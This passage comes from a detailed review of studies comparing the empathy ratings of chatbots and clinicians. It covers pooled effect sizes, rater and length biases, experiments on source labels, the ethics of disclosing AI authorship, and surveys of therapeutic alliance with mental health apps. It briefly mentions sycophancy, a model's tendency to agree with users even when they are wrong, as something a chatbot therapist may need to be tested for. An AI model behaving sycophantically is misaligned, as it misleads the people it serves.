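| Five neurologists writing together | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) |
| Dermatologists, replying to their own patients | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 (−1.52 to −0.46) |

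Howcroft and colleagues report an I² of 97%, meaning that nearly all of the variation between these results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The interval from 0.54 to 1.20 is for the average across studies, so the result of a new study could easily fall outside it. Judging by the spread among the nine GPT-4 studies, the result of another one could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to 2.1. The GPT-4 studies had a higher average than the four GPT-3.5 studies (1.03 against 0.51), but that difference could be chance.

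In a second synthesis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) included ten studies, pooled the empathy ratings from four, and found a standardised mean difference of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60). This synthesis adds less than it seems to because six of the ten studies are also in the earlier review: those on Reddit questions, the German site, autism, multiple sclerosis, internal medicine messages and online mental health support. Their search ended in March 2025, so the review doesn't cover newer models either.

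The figure of 1.02 is also hard to reproduce. Richter and colleagues count the study by Ayers and colleagues among the four in their methods, but in their results they replace it with a study of inflammatory bowel disease by Yan and colleagues (2025), in which ChatGPT and gastroenterologists scored almost the same for empathy (3.98 and 3.95 out of 5). A simple average of that study's effect size and those in the table for the other three would be about 0.6. The estimate of 0.87 is the better one to use, if only because its calculation is easier to follow.

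### Whom the chatbots were compared with

The physicians on r/AskDocs were unpaid volunteers writing to strangers, without medical records and probably without expecting to hear from them again. Their answers averaged 52 words. Such quick replies are weak evidence of how the same physicians would write to patients they had treated for years.

Five of the 13 pooled studies used answers from public forums, and their effects average 1.3. The effects in the other eight average 0.6. These are simple averages of studies that differ in many other ways, but they suggest that clinicians look worse in comparisons that use forum answers. Clinicians answered their own patients with access to the patients' records in only two of the 15 studies in the review. The chatbot had a modest advantage in one of these, on internal medicine, and the doctors had a large advantage in the other, on dermatology.

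*Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that a gap in empathy ratings can be large because the human answers were poor. Its questions came from autistic patients in China. ChatGPT averaged 3.64 for empathy, almost the same as in the Reddit study, but the physicians averaged 3.13, about a point higher than the physicians on Reddit. As a result, the gap in the share of answers rated empathic was much smaller, with 62% for ChatGPT and 44% for the physicians, compared with 45% and 5% in the Reddit study. A Chinese chatbot, ERNIE Bot, did no better than the physicians. The two studies used different raters, languages and versions of ChatGPT, so the match between the ChatGPT scores may be a coincidence.

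Empathy also didn't determine which answers to the autism questions raters preferred. Richter and colleagues report that the raters preferred the physicians' answers 46.9% of the time and ChatGPT's 34.9%, and found the physicians' answers slightly more useful.

The two studies in which humans scored higher than chatbots both concerned skin problems, though dermatology itself may have little to do with the result. Reynolds and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5 with dermatologists writing to their own patients. Physician raters found the dermatologists clearly more empathic. Raters without medical training also rated the dermatologists higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

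In the other study, *Conversational AI in health*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked 18 people with real skin concerns to chat live with either a dermatologist or Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model supervised by a dermatologist. The researchers counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in the transcripts instead of asking for ratings. The dermatologists used more of these overall, but the model used more expressions of compassion. Nobody had instructed the model to sound empathic. Counting is also a crude measure, because thanking the patient five times adds more to the total than one well-chosen remark.

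Unlike the Reddit volunteers, the dermatologists in both studies had some kind of relationship or conversation with the patient. This may explain the exceptions, and the bowel disease study gives the idea some support. Its overall empathy scores were equal, but raters found ChatGPT less empathic than the physicians in excerpts from consultations that ran over several messages. With so few studies, though, the age of the models or the way researchers measured empathy could explain the exceptions just as well.

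### Length

ChatGPT's answers in the Reddit study averaged 211 words, about four times as many as the physicians'. Raters may see length as a sign of effort. Ayers and colleagues tried to check this by looking separately at the longer physician answers. The share of evaluations favoring the chatbot fell from 78.6% overall to 71.4% where the physician's answer was longer than the median, and to 62.0% where it was among the longest quarter. However, a physician's answer needed little more than 62 words to be in that quarter, so even this comparison was between long and short texts.

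A better way to test the effect of length is to ask the chatbot for shorter answers. In *Comparing Provider and ChatGPT Responses to Breast Reconstruction Patient Questions*, Soroudi, Gozali and colleagues (2024) took ten questions from patients' messages and asked two versions of ChatGPT for both full and brief answers. Medical students rated the chatbots' answers 2.9 out of 5 for empathy on average, and the clinicians' answers 2.0. Howcroft and colleagues report that the brief answers alone did not score significantly higher than the clinicians' answers. This suggests that length may affect the ratings, but ten questions are too few to show that brief chatbot answers and clinicians' answers are equally empathic. A chatbot asked to be brief may also cut empathic sentences first, since it will probably keep the medical advice.

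Longer answers alone don't seem to earn higher empathy ratings. In *Accuracy and empathy of AI-based conversational chatbots* (Shehab, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026), eight dental specialists rated three chatbots' answers to 14 questions about jaw disorders. DeepSeek's answers averaged 574 words and Claude's 187, yet most answers from both got the middle score for empathy. Length and empathy were not significantly correlated within any chatbot's answers. The study had no human answers for comparison, and correlations based on 14 answers can miss a moderate effect.

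Researchers can also match the lengths from the start. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes an experiment in which the team chose excerpts from real therapy sessions that were similar to ChatGPT excerpts in length, topic and complexity. Readers who did not know the source rated ChatGPT higher for empathy. There were only three excerpts of each kind, so the result could depend on which ones the researchers picked. Still, it suggests that length explains part of the chatbots' advantage but probably not all of it.

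### The raters and their scales

In all 15 studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review, the raters were observers. Most were health professionals, but some studies used students, members of the public or patients with the same condition. *Large Language Models and Empathy*, a 2024 review, states that "patients preferred the chatbot's responses" in the Reddit study, although the raters were clinicians.

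The choice of rater can change the result. In the lupus study, rheumatologists who rated answers in Chinese found ChatGPT significantly more empathic than the human specialists, while patients saw no clear difference. For the answers in English, patients rated ChatGPT 1.32 points higher for empathy on a scale from 0 to 10, but the rheumatologists saw no clear difference.

*Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (2025) reports a patient panel's ratings of answers by physicians and a chatbot to messages from people with cancer. For questions seeking information, both had a median empathy score of 4, though the distribution slightly favoured the physicians. For questions about medical decisions, the panel rated the physicians' answers "mostly trustworthy" about half the time and the chatbot's only 12% of the time.

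Raters may also guess who wrote an answer from its style, even when phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" have been deleted. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025) compared physicians' and ChatGPT's advice on drug treatment and asked three evaluators to identify the chatbot's answers. Two recognised all 70 and the third recognised 69. The chatbot's answers were more than twice as long (a median of 186 words against 77), which was probably one clue. If raters in other studies were as accurate, many "blinded" scores could partly reflect raters' attitudes to AI.

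Fourteen of the 15 studies in the review measured empathy without a validated scale. Their questions also differed. Raters in one study judged how "empathetic or friendly" an answer was, raters in another judged compassion, and a third study defined empathy by respect, communication, compassion and emotional connection. In the internal medicine study, reviewers first decided whether a draft was usable and could then select empathy as a reason. Yet Howick (2025), one of the review's authors, says in *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, an article for the general public, that raters used "validated assessment tools".

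Howcroft and colleagues assessed the studies with ROBINS-I, a tool for judging how far flaws in a non-randomised study could distort its result. They rated nine studies at moderate risk of bias and six at serious risk. Seven studies used questions selected by the researchers, which could favour one side. In some studies, a human expert blocked unsafe chatbot replies before anyone rated them, so the scores reflect the expert's screening as well as the chatbot's replies.

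### The multiple sclerosis study

Only one study in the review, *ChatGPT vs. neurologists* (Maida, Moccia and colleagues, 2024), used the CARE measure. In it, 1,133 Italians with multiple sclerosis responded to an online form. They read two sets of answers to four common questions, one written by GPT-3.5 and the other by five neurologists who had agreed on the wording. Because the raters had the disease, they were better proxies than most for patients who ask such questions, though they had not asked these themselves. After adjustment for age, education and other factors, ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher on the CARE measure.

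ChatGPT's average score was higher than the neurologists' by about 3% of the available range, on a scale from 10 to 50. The same gap would appear if one patient in seven had given ChatGPT one point more on each of the ten items and the rest had scored both equally. The standardised difference is 0.15, below the usual threshold for a small effect. A random ChatGPT score has about a 54% chance of being higher than a random neurologists' score. With over a thousand raters, even a difference this small is statistically significant.

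Almost all of it comes from one question.

| Patient's question | ChatGPT's CARE score | Neurologists' CARE score | Preferred ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness in summer | 34.2 | 28.9 | 69% |
| A new lesion on a brain scan | 31.3 | 30.9 | 59% |
| Tiredness when walking: is it a relapse? | 32.4 | 31.6 | 39% |
| Safety of a prescribed antibiotic | 29.5 | 30.9 | 38% |

Without the question about summer, the average difference is close to zero. On the question about a possible relapse, patients found ChatGPT's answer slightly more empathic, but most preferred the neurologists' answer. Satisfaction did not differ overall. Maida and colleagues suggest that patients may have taken ChatGPT's informal tone and its invitations to write again as empathy.

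The neurologists' and ChatGPT's answers both averaged about 31 or 32 points. The British patients in the trial by Bishop and colleagues gave their primary care practitioners about 39 after a consultation. The two groups of patients differ in country and illness, among other things, so the gap is hard to interpret, but neither the neurologists nor ChatGPT scored especially well with patients who had only a text to judge.

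### Newer models

Most of the pooled studies tested models from 2022 and 2023. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on health questions from Reddit. Assessors rated how strongly they agreed that an answer had each of ten qualities, including empathy. They rated physicians' replies significantly lower than the AI answers on every quality except the use of references.

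For empathy, more than 90% of the ratings of Gemini were favourable. GPT-5 fell short of that level and scored significantly lower than Gemini. Raters therefore don't necessarily find a newer model more empathic, and results for one company's chatbot can't be assumed to apply to others. The human answers again came from Reddit, so this study can't show how newer models compare with clinicians who know the patient.

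### Ratings of whole therapy sessions

A therapy session requires more than a good reply to one message, because the therapist has to follow a plan and adjust it as the client responds. Researchers can have observers rate transcripts of complete sessions on scales that supervisors use for human therapists. Most of this work concerns cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

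In an experiment described by Psychiatric News (2025), Acevedo and colleagues gave an experienced psychiatrist and GPT-3.5 the same clinical scenarios. Each held 45-minute sessions with a role-playing patient, and the psychiatrist used only text chat. Seventy-five mental health professionals then rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale without knowing that AI was involved. Of these, 43% considered the psychiatrist very skilful and 16% said the same of GPT-3.5. The experiment tested only one psychiatrist and an old model, so it can't show how chatbots compare with therapists in general, but the result differs sharply from the ratings of single answers.

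Arthur Herbener and colleagues at Aarhus University ran a larger study, *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, in which participants discussed real concerns. Sixty-five students with mild or moderate distress, such as perfectionism or fear of giving presentations, each had a 30-minute session with a chatbot (Dolan, 2026, *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*). A second language model monitored the time and the conversation, and prompted the chatbot to move to the next phase. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, where 40 out of 66 is the usual threshold for competence. The chatbot reached that threshold in 30 of the 65 sessions.

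For comparison, Herbener and colleagues combined 18 earlier studies that scored human therapists on the same scale. The therapists averaged 40.3 and the chatbot 38.1 after adjustment, a standardised difference of about −0.3. The difference was only −0.08 against the six high-quality studies and could be chance, and the chatbot scored higher than the therapists in five medium-quality studies. The overall deficit must therefore come mainly from the remaining studies, which makes it less convincing.

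The chatbot did better than the therapists on general skills, which include warmth and communicating empathy. It did worse on techniques specific to the therapy, such as identifying a client's key beliefs and adapting the treatment to that person. This could explain why chatbots do so well when raters see only one answer, which leaves plenty of room for warmth but very little for treatment technique.

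The comparison also has weaknesses. The graduate students knew they were rating a chatbot, and the scale was meant for recordings, where raters can hear a therapist's voice. The therapists in the earlier studies may also have had clients with more serious problems. Herbener told Dolan that a full test of a chatbot therapist may need new measures of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

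## What changes when people are told who wrote the answer

In the blinded experiments, researchers hid who wrote each answer so that opinions about AI could not affect the scores. Outside an experiment, people usually have some idea of who is writing to them, from the name at the end of a message or the app they opened. A source label is what researchers tell a participant about the author, and it may be false.

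Researchers can use a two-by-two design to separate the effect of an answer's wording from the effect of its label. They take answers from a chatbot and from people, and label each kind as a chatbot's work for some readers and as a person's for others. Differences in ratings between different texts with the same label come from the wording, while differences between the same texts with different labels come from what readers believe about the author.

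### The Reddit answers with true and false labels

Mollie Ruben, Danielle Blanch-Hartigan and Judith Hall used this design in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, published in December 2025. They took 65 of the Reddit questions that Ayers and colleagues had collected, along with the physicians' and ChatGPT's answers. Each of 1,454 American adults read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer from 1 to 5.

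One question came from a 28-year-old who might have a narrowed aorta and had read that people who aren't treated for it in infancy live to 35 on average. The physician explained that the figure applied to people who never get treatment, and wrote, "YOU are not a statistic." ChatGPT called the anxiety understandable, said surgery was possible, and suggested that a mental health professional might help. Some participants who read ChatGPT's answers believed a physician had written them, and some who read the physicians' answers believed ChatGPT had.

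| Who wrote the answer | Who participants thought wrote it | Empathy | Quality | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Physician | 3.65 | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 3.10 | 2.76 |

When the answers were labeled correctly, the chatbot's scored 0.72 points higher for empathy than the physicians' (3.30 against 2.58). Presenting the chatbot's answers as a physician's raised their score by another 0.35. The physicians' answers scored 0.25 lower when participants thought a chatbot had written them.

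The wording therefore mattered more than the label. Averaged over both labels, the chatbot's text scored 1.02 points higher than the physicians'. Averaged over both texts, the chatbot label cost 0.30 points. The gap between honestly labelled answers is the difference between these two figures:

honest gap = advantage of the chatbot's text − cost of the chatbot label = 1.02 − 0.30 = 0.72

A chatbot that identifies itself can outscore physicians only if people's preference for its text is larger than the drop in ratings caused by the label. If the physicians had written answers that people liked more, the same label could have eliminated the chatbot's lead.

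Ruben and colleagues also examined how the texts differed. Eleven students, who didn't know that any of the answers came from a chatbot, scored each answer on 13 features from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). The biggest difference was in how rushed the answers seemed, with the physicians averaging 2.42 and the chatbot 1.11. The chatbot scored higher for active listening (2.41 against 1.56), collaborative language (2.37 against 1.42) and validation (1.81 against 1.19). The two used equal amounts of medical jargon. Sympathetic phrases were thus only part of the difference. But the physicians' answers were much shorter, which alone could make them seem rushed.

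### The missing participants

Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and analysed 1,454. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check, could not summarise the patient's question, or misidentified the reply's supposed author. This left 978 people in the two groups with the physician label but only 476 in the two with the chatbot label. The article describes the assignment as random but does not report the intended group sizes or how many people were excluded from each group.

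If the two groups started out the same size, the researchers kept 79% of the people with the physician label and 38% of those with the chatbot label. If both groups instead lost the same share of people, the physician group must have started about twice as large.

A similar experiment makes it seem more likely that the groups were unequal from the start. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to rate relationship advice and excluded 288 of 931 participants for misremembering their instructions. After these exclusions, the group with the AI label was still larger than the group with the human label (268 against 218). In a second experiment with clearer labels, the groups were almost equal (255 and 245). People therefore don't seem especially prone to forget that a text came from AI.

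However, Ruben's participants also read that the question came from a forum called AskDocs, so anyone who skimmed the label might have guessed that a physician had answered. That guess would have been correct in the physician-label groups but would have gotten participants excluded from the chatbot-label groups. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The uncertainty matters little for the comparison of texts. Under each label, similar numbers of people had read the chatbot's and the physicians' answers (246 and 230 with the chatbot label, 475 and 503 with the physician label), so the loss of participants does not seem to have depended on the text. The estimate of the label's effect is less certain. If exclusions caused the imbalance, the chatbot-label groups contain only people who noticed the label, while the physician-label groups also contain some who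 guessed. The comparison of truthfully labelled answers has the same weakness, because it also compares groups with different labels. But the bias would have to be more than twice as large as the label's estimated effect to account for the whole gap of 0.72.

The article also gives overall averages of 3.25 for the chatbot's answers and 2.60 for the physicians'. If both calculations used the same ratings with ordinary weights, each overall average would fall between the two group averages it combines, but neither does. The chatbot scores higher either way, but the exact size of its lead is uncertain.

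### The size of the label effect

Other experiments have found a label effect without such heavy exclusions. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed people four conversations about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT drafted the advice and a physician edited it. All participants read the same text, but they were told it came from a physician, an AI, or a physician working with AI.

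In the first study, with 1,050 participants, people who believed a physician had written the advice rated it more empathic than those who believed an AI had, with a standardised difference of 0.27. They also rated it more reliable, but no easier to understand. A second study, with 1,230 people chosen to resemble the British population, produced the same pattern. Its participants were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI had been involved.

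These effects are small. In the first study, the label accounted for about 2% of the variation in empathy ratings. Ruben and colleagues report 17%, but their figures suggest that they averaged the ratings for each question before testing the label. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between readers, so the label accounts for a larger share of what remains. The 2% is a better guide to how much a label affects any one person's opinion.

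The label also affects people who ask for support with their own problems. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies about their own emotional situations. The researchers attributed some of the replies to people. Participants found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The result held across reply lengths, response delays and language models. Because AI wrote every reply, the studies can't show whether participants would have preferred correctly labelled replies from real people.

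The label mattered most when a reply emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. Festor and colleagues found something similar with advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. They asked readers separately whether the author seemed to detect the friend's emotions and whether the author seemed to have had similar emotions or experiences. In the first experiment, advice correctly labelled as AI-written scored higher than advice correctly labelled as human-written for detecting emotions (3.98 against 3.58), but lower for having had similar emotions or experiences (3.23 against 3.46).

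Festor and colleagues interpret their experiments as limited evidence for a bias against AI. The AI label had no statistically significant effect in the first experiment, but it lowered ratings of overall quality and shared emotion in the second. Their threshold was strict, since they counted a result as significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 1% of the time. In the first experiment, average ratings were lower with the AI label than with the human label in all eight comparisons (four ratings for each kind of text). This looks more like a small penalty that the experiment could not confirm than like no penalty.

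The best evidence from patients comes from Duke University's health system in North Carolina. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 members of an advisory committee, almost all of them current or former patients. The members read imaginary exchanges about a prescription refill, a side effect, and a scan that might show cancer. Physicians wrote one reply to each message as they normally would, and GPT-3.5 wrote another. Each reply appeared with a statement that the clinician had written it, a statement that AI had, or no statement.

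The patients rated the AI's replies higher than the clinician's, by 0.30 points out of 5 for satisfaction and 0.43 for feeling cared for. Being told that AI had written the reply lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with being told that the clinician had. Whether the message was about a refill or possible cancer made no clear difference.

All three experiments below used five-point scales. The honest gap in the last column is the text's advantage in ratings minus the drop in ratings caused by the label.

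| Experiment and rating | Advantage of the AI's text | Cost of the AI label | Honest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruben and colleagues, empathy | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment, overall quality | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Cavalier and colleagues, satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The ratings measure different things, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the advantage of the chatbot's text varies much more between rows than the amount by which an AI label lowers ratings. When answers are labeled accurately, the Reddit answers show by far the largest gap between chatbot and physician ratings, mainly because people liked the physicians' texts so much less than the chatbot's.

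### The disclosure problem

In Ruben's experiment, the highest empathy ratings came from people who were wrong about who wrote the answer. A clinic that cared only about such ratings would therefore let a chatbot write its messages and put a doctor's name on them. Even the name might be unnecessary, since replies with no stated author did about as well in the Duke survey as those attributed to the clinician. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients assume a human author unless told otherwise.

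Ruben and colleagues call disclosing the use of AI "an ethical imperative". Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and that hiding it would worsen an existing imbalance of power between patients and clinicians. They also point out that disclosure made little difference to satisfaction. Readers were satisfied with 78% of replies carrying the AI statement and 82% of those attributed to the clinician. Han and colleagues also reject such findings as a justification for hiding the use of AI.

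Cavalier and colleagues discuss a practical objection from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby that a bare statement that AI was involved may mean little to patients, while a full account of the technology and its risks may overwhelm them. As a compromise, each patient could decide how much to be told, but Cavalier and colleagues expect this to be difficult in practice.

Different wording might reduce how much disclosure lowers ratings. When Cavalier and colleagues asked patients to rank five disclosure statements, the most popular, ranked first by a third of respondents, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That statement is vague because it names the doctor as the author and doesn't mention AI, so a patient could think it refers to a spellchecker. The ranking also doesn't show whether this wording would improve ratings of the message. In experiments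 by Reis and colleagues, participants rated advice attributed to a physician working with AI no more empathic than advice attributed to AI alone, which gives reason to doubt that it would.

A doctor who is open about using AI may also lose patients. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician after seeing information about them. The physician scored 4.00 for empathy when the information didn't mention AI, but between 3.72 and 3.82 when it said the physician used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. People were also less willing to make an appointment with a physician who used AI, even if only for administration. Unless everyone has to disclose their use of AI, doctors who don't mention it therefore have an advantage over those who do.

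That advantage may not last. Rubin and colleagues found that people who suspected AI was involved in a supposedly human reply rated it as less empathic, even though nobody had suggested this. As more patients learn that clinics use chatbots for correspondence, they may start to suspect messages that doctors wrote themselves. This could make those doctors seem less empathic. In Ruben's experiment, physicians received the lowest score, 2.33, when readers thought they were a chatbot.

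Reis and colleagues call the lower ratings an "anti-AI bias" and want to find ways to counteract it. That description is partly fair in their experiment, because a physician had checked the advice and readers had no good reason to trust it less under one label than another. But the author's identity is relevant to empathy. "I'm sorry you're going through this" is some evidence of concern when a doctor writes it, but not when a chatbot does. A patient who lowers the rating after learning the truth may be correcting a mistake, in which case the extra 0.35 points from a false label measure how far the patient was misled.

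### Better human answers

The strongest reply to the disclosure problem is that a chatbot may not need to hide that it wrote the answer. In Ruben's experiment, the chatbot outscored the physicians even when participants knew who had written each answer. But the physicians were Reddit volunteers, a limitation that Ruben and colleagues acknowledge.

The Duke survey used more realistic replies, and the chatbot's lead in satisfaction with truthfully labeled replies shrank to about 0.17 points. That figure depends on only three pairs of messages, so different physician replies could have produced a larger lead or none.

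Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked participants to describe a difficult situation in their own lives and sent each a reply from either a person or Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat. The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard, but the AI label made them feel less heard. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by human and AI replies that were correctly labelled. In the therapy-excerpt experiment that PsyPost describes, ChatGPT also lost its lead once the readers, 84 graduate students of clinical psychology, learned that a machine had written its text.

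In other experiments, people have still rated AI replies above those of skilled human writers. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between accurately labelled human and AI replies. One of their four studies used human replies selected for quality, some from trained crisis responders. Across the studies, participants chose human replies more often, but when they chose AI, they rated its replies higher and felt more heard. Participants who liked AI probably chose it more often and so supplied more of its ratings, which makes these results weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. The preference for humans still matters, because patients who avoid a chatbot can't benefit from its replies.

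All of this evidence on emotional support concerns personal troubles rather than a doctor's advice to a patient. The best test of whether the chatbot's lead carries over to messages between patients and doctors is the cancer study, *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*. Bai and colleagues collected 4,257 real consultations in which 17 Chinese oncologists had answered new and existing patients. The panel of 20 patients rated these answers and GPT-4's without being told who wrote them.

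For questions about treatment decisions, the panel gave the oncologists a median empathy score of 4 and GPT-4 a median of 2. It rated 70% of the oncologists' answers "great" or "excellent" for empathy, compared with 17% of GPT-4's. If the AI label lowers ratings about as much here as elsewhere, labeling the answers correctly would widen the gap.

The oncologists in the study may have been better communicators than most. The researchers invited 60, and the 17 who took part volunteered their own correspondence. GPT-4 also received no instructions about how to reply. Surprisingly, three other oncologists judged the same answers and found GPT-4's more empathic than their colleagues'. On questions asking for an explanation, they rated 76% of GPT-4's answers "great" or "excellent", compared with 6% of the physicians'. If Bai and colleagues had relied on professional raters, as most of the blinded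 studies did, they would have concluded that the chatbot's answers were more empathic.

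## What users report after talking with a chatbot

The oncologists and patients who disagreed about GPT-4's empathy were all reading answers to other people's questions. Someone who has talked with a chatbot can judge things that a reader can't, such as whether its questions followed from what they just told it. Researchers have collected such judgements mainly from people who consulted a chatbot about a medical complaint and from users of mental health apps.

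### Medical consultations

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, published in Nature in 2025, compared it with primary care physicians in 159 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. Actors played the patients and did not know whether they were talking to AMIE or a physician. They then filled in a questionnaire, which the 2024 preprint, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, reproduces. They used a five-point scale from "poor" to "very good" to rate, for example, how well the other party had listened and put them at ease. The actors rated AMIE higher than the physicians on 25 of 26 measures.

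*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), which tested a version of AMIE that could interpret images, describes the procedure in more detail. For each case, the same actor chatted once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order, and rated each conversation straight afterwards, so a strict or generous actor couldn't favour either side. But actors are still a kind of proxy rater. Although they take part in the conversation, their worries are scripted, and they aren't harmed if the doctor misses something.

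The physicians in these studies also had to type, which is not how they normally talk to patients. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) let physicians use video instead, and tested AMIE by both video and text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the actors gave AMIE 0.76 for empathy by video and 0.70 by text, and gave the physicians 0.69. AMIE's lead over the physicians by video could easily be chance, and the two scored the same for listening (0.87). Because physicians on video scored almost the same for empathy as AMIE by text, having to type may partly explain why physicians scored lower in the earlier studies, although AMIE also changed between the studies.

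The review by Howcroft and colleagues took its result for reception nurses from a trial that Wan and colleagues (2024) ran at the reception of a Chinese hospital. Observers rated empathy in that trial, so the chatbot's higher score doesn't show how the people at the reception desk felt.

The best evidence from real patients comes from a Boston study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). In it, 100 patients of a primary care practice chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent appointment. A physician watched each chat through screen sharing and could stop it, but never had to. The patients then rated the conversation. Three physicians from a panel of eight later read each transcript and rated the AI's empathy from 1 ("not at all empathic") to 5 ("extremely empathic"). Their median rating was 5 for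 92 of the 98 conversations analyzed.

Most patients also rated AMIE's empathy favourably, but less highly than the physicians did. The same was true of the three other questions both groups answered, on understanding the patient's concerns, addressing them and looking after the patient's welfare. The patients' ratings were also lower than those of actors in earlier studies. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this may reflect the limits of simulated consultations. Another possible reason is that the Boston patients knew they were talking to an AI, while the actors in the blinded studies did not.

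The patients' reservations were mainly about trust. Fewer than half thought AMIE would keep their information confidential, or found it honest and trustworthy. In interviews with 20 of the patients, participants often described AMIE as empathetic and human-like, and said its plain language made them feel understood.

The patients did not rate their own physicians on the same questions, so these ratings cannot be compared with ratings of human doctors. The patients also knew that a physician was watching, and they completed the questionnaire after that physician had discussed the chat with them and corrected any errors. Their ratings may therefore partly reflect goodwill towards the physician. The study also excluded people whose main complaint concerned their mental health, for whom empathy might matter most. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work, and many of the authors are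 Google employees.

### Alliance surveys of mental health apps

Researchers who survey users of mental health chatbots often use the WAI-SR, the 12-item alliance questionnaire, with the chatbot's name in place of "therapist". Scores run from 1 to 5.

In the largest survey, *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 36,070 people who had started using Woebot within the previous five days. The average alliance score was 3.36. Users scored the bond at 3.84, agreement on goals at 3.25 and agreement on tasks at 2.99. More than half of the users screened positive for depression.

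Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, surveyed 1,205 users of a similar app, all with symptoms of anxiety or depression. Wysa lets people type freely, but at the time an in-house team wrote its replies, not a generative model. Within five days of installing it, users rated their alliance with Wysa at an average of 3.64 overall and 3.98 for the bond. Three days later, the 226 people who answered again averaged 3.75 overall. Beatty and colleagues conclude that alliance improved over time, but their test found no significant difference. The people who answered twice may also have liked Wysa more from the start.

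Researchers searched Wysa users' messages for words that might indicate a bond. They found expressions of gratitude from 212 people. They also found that 87 people addressed Wysa as if it were a person and 15 complained that it misunderstood them. One user told the app, "You're the only person that helps me". However, the search terms for gratitude included "thank you", which many people write out of habit.

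Clare, a generative chatbot that people can phone or text, averaged 3.76 in its first survey, the highest of the three apps. Researchers recruited the 527 participants through online advertisements. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026) followed the same group for eight weeks in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*.

Scores were higher still among parents in Argentina and Paraguay who used Pat, a generative chatbot that teaches ways to manage children's difficult behaviour. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* (Mostovoy, Pineda and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 4.10, 4.10 and 4.04 after four, eight and twelve weeks. Parents surveyed at eight weeks had exchanged an average of 726 messages with Pat.

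| Chatbot | Who answered | When | Average alliance | Links to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | 36,070 of 177,212 eligible users (20%) | Within 5 days of first use | 3.36 | Four of the five authors were employees with stock options, and the fifth had received fees |
| Wysa | 1,205 of 67,215 people invited (1.8%) | Within 5 days of installing | 3.64 | Wysa Inc. is among the authors' affiliations |
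| Wysa, second survey | 226 of the 1,205 (19%) | 3 days later | 3.75 | As above |
| Clare | 527 people in the first survey | Start of the study | 3.76 | Hospital researchers managed the data, without company access |
| Pat | 54, 43 and 20 parents | Weeks 4, 8 and 12 | 4.10, 4.10, 4.04 | ParenteAI, Pat's developer, is among the authors' affiliations |

Wysa's 1.8% is only partly a response rate, because the researchers also excluded people without enough symptoms and people who had bought something in the app.

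Pat's scores are hard to compare with the others because the parents also attended groups led by a therapist, who assigned them lessons with Pat and discussed the lessons at the next meeting. A parent who liked the therapist may have rated Pat more generously. Mostovoy and colleagues acknowledge this, but also suggest that people and AI together can produce a stronger alliance than either alone. They couldn't test this, because every parent had both. The average scores stayed steady, but individual parents' views may have changed, since 59 of the 88 parents answered only once and nobody answered three times.

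### The comparison with human therapists

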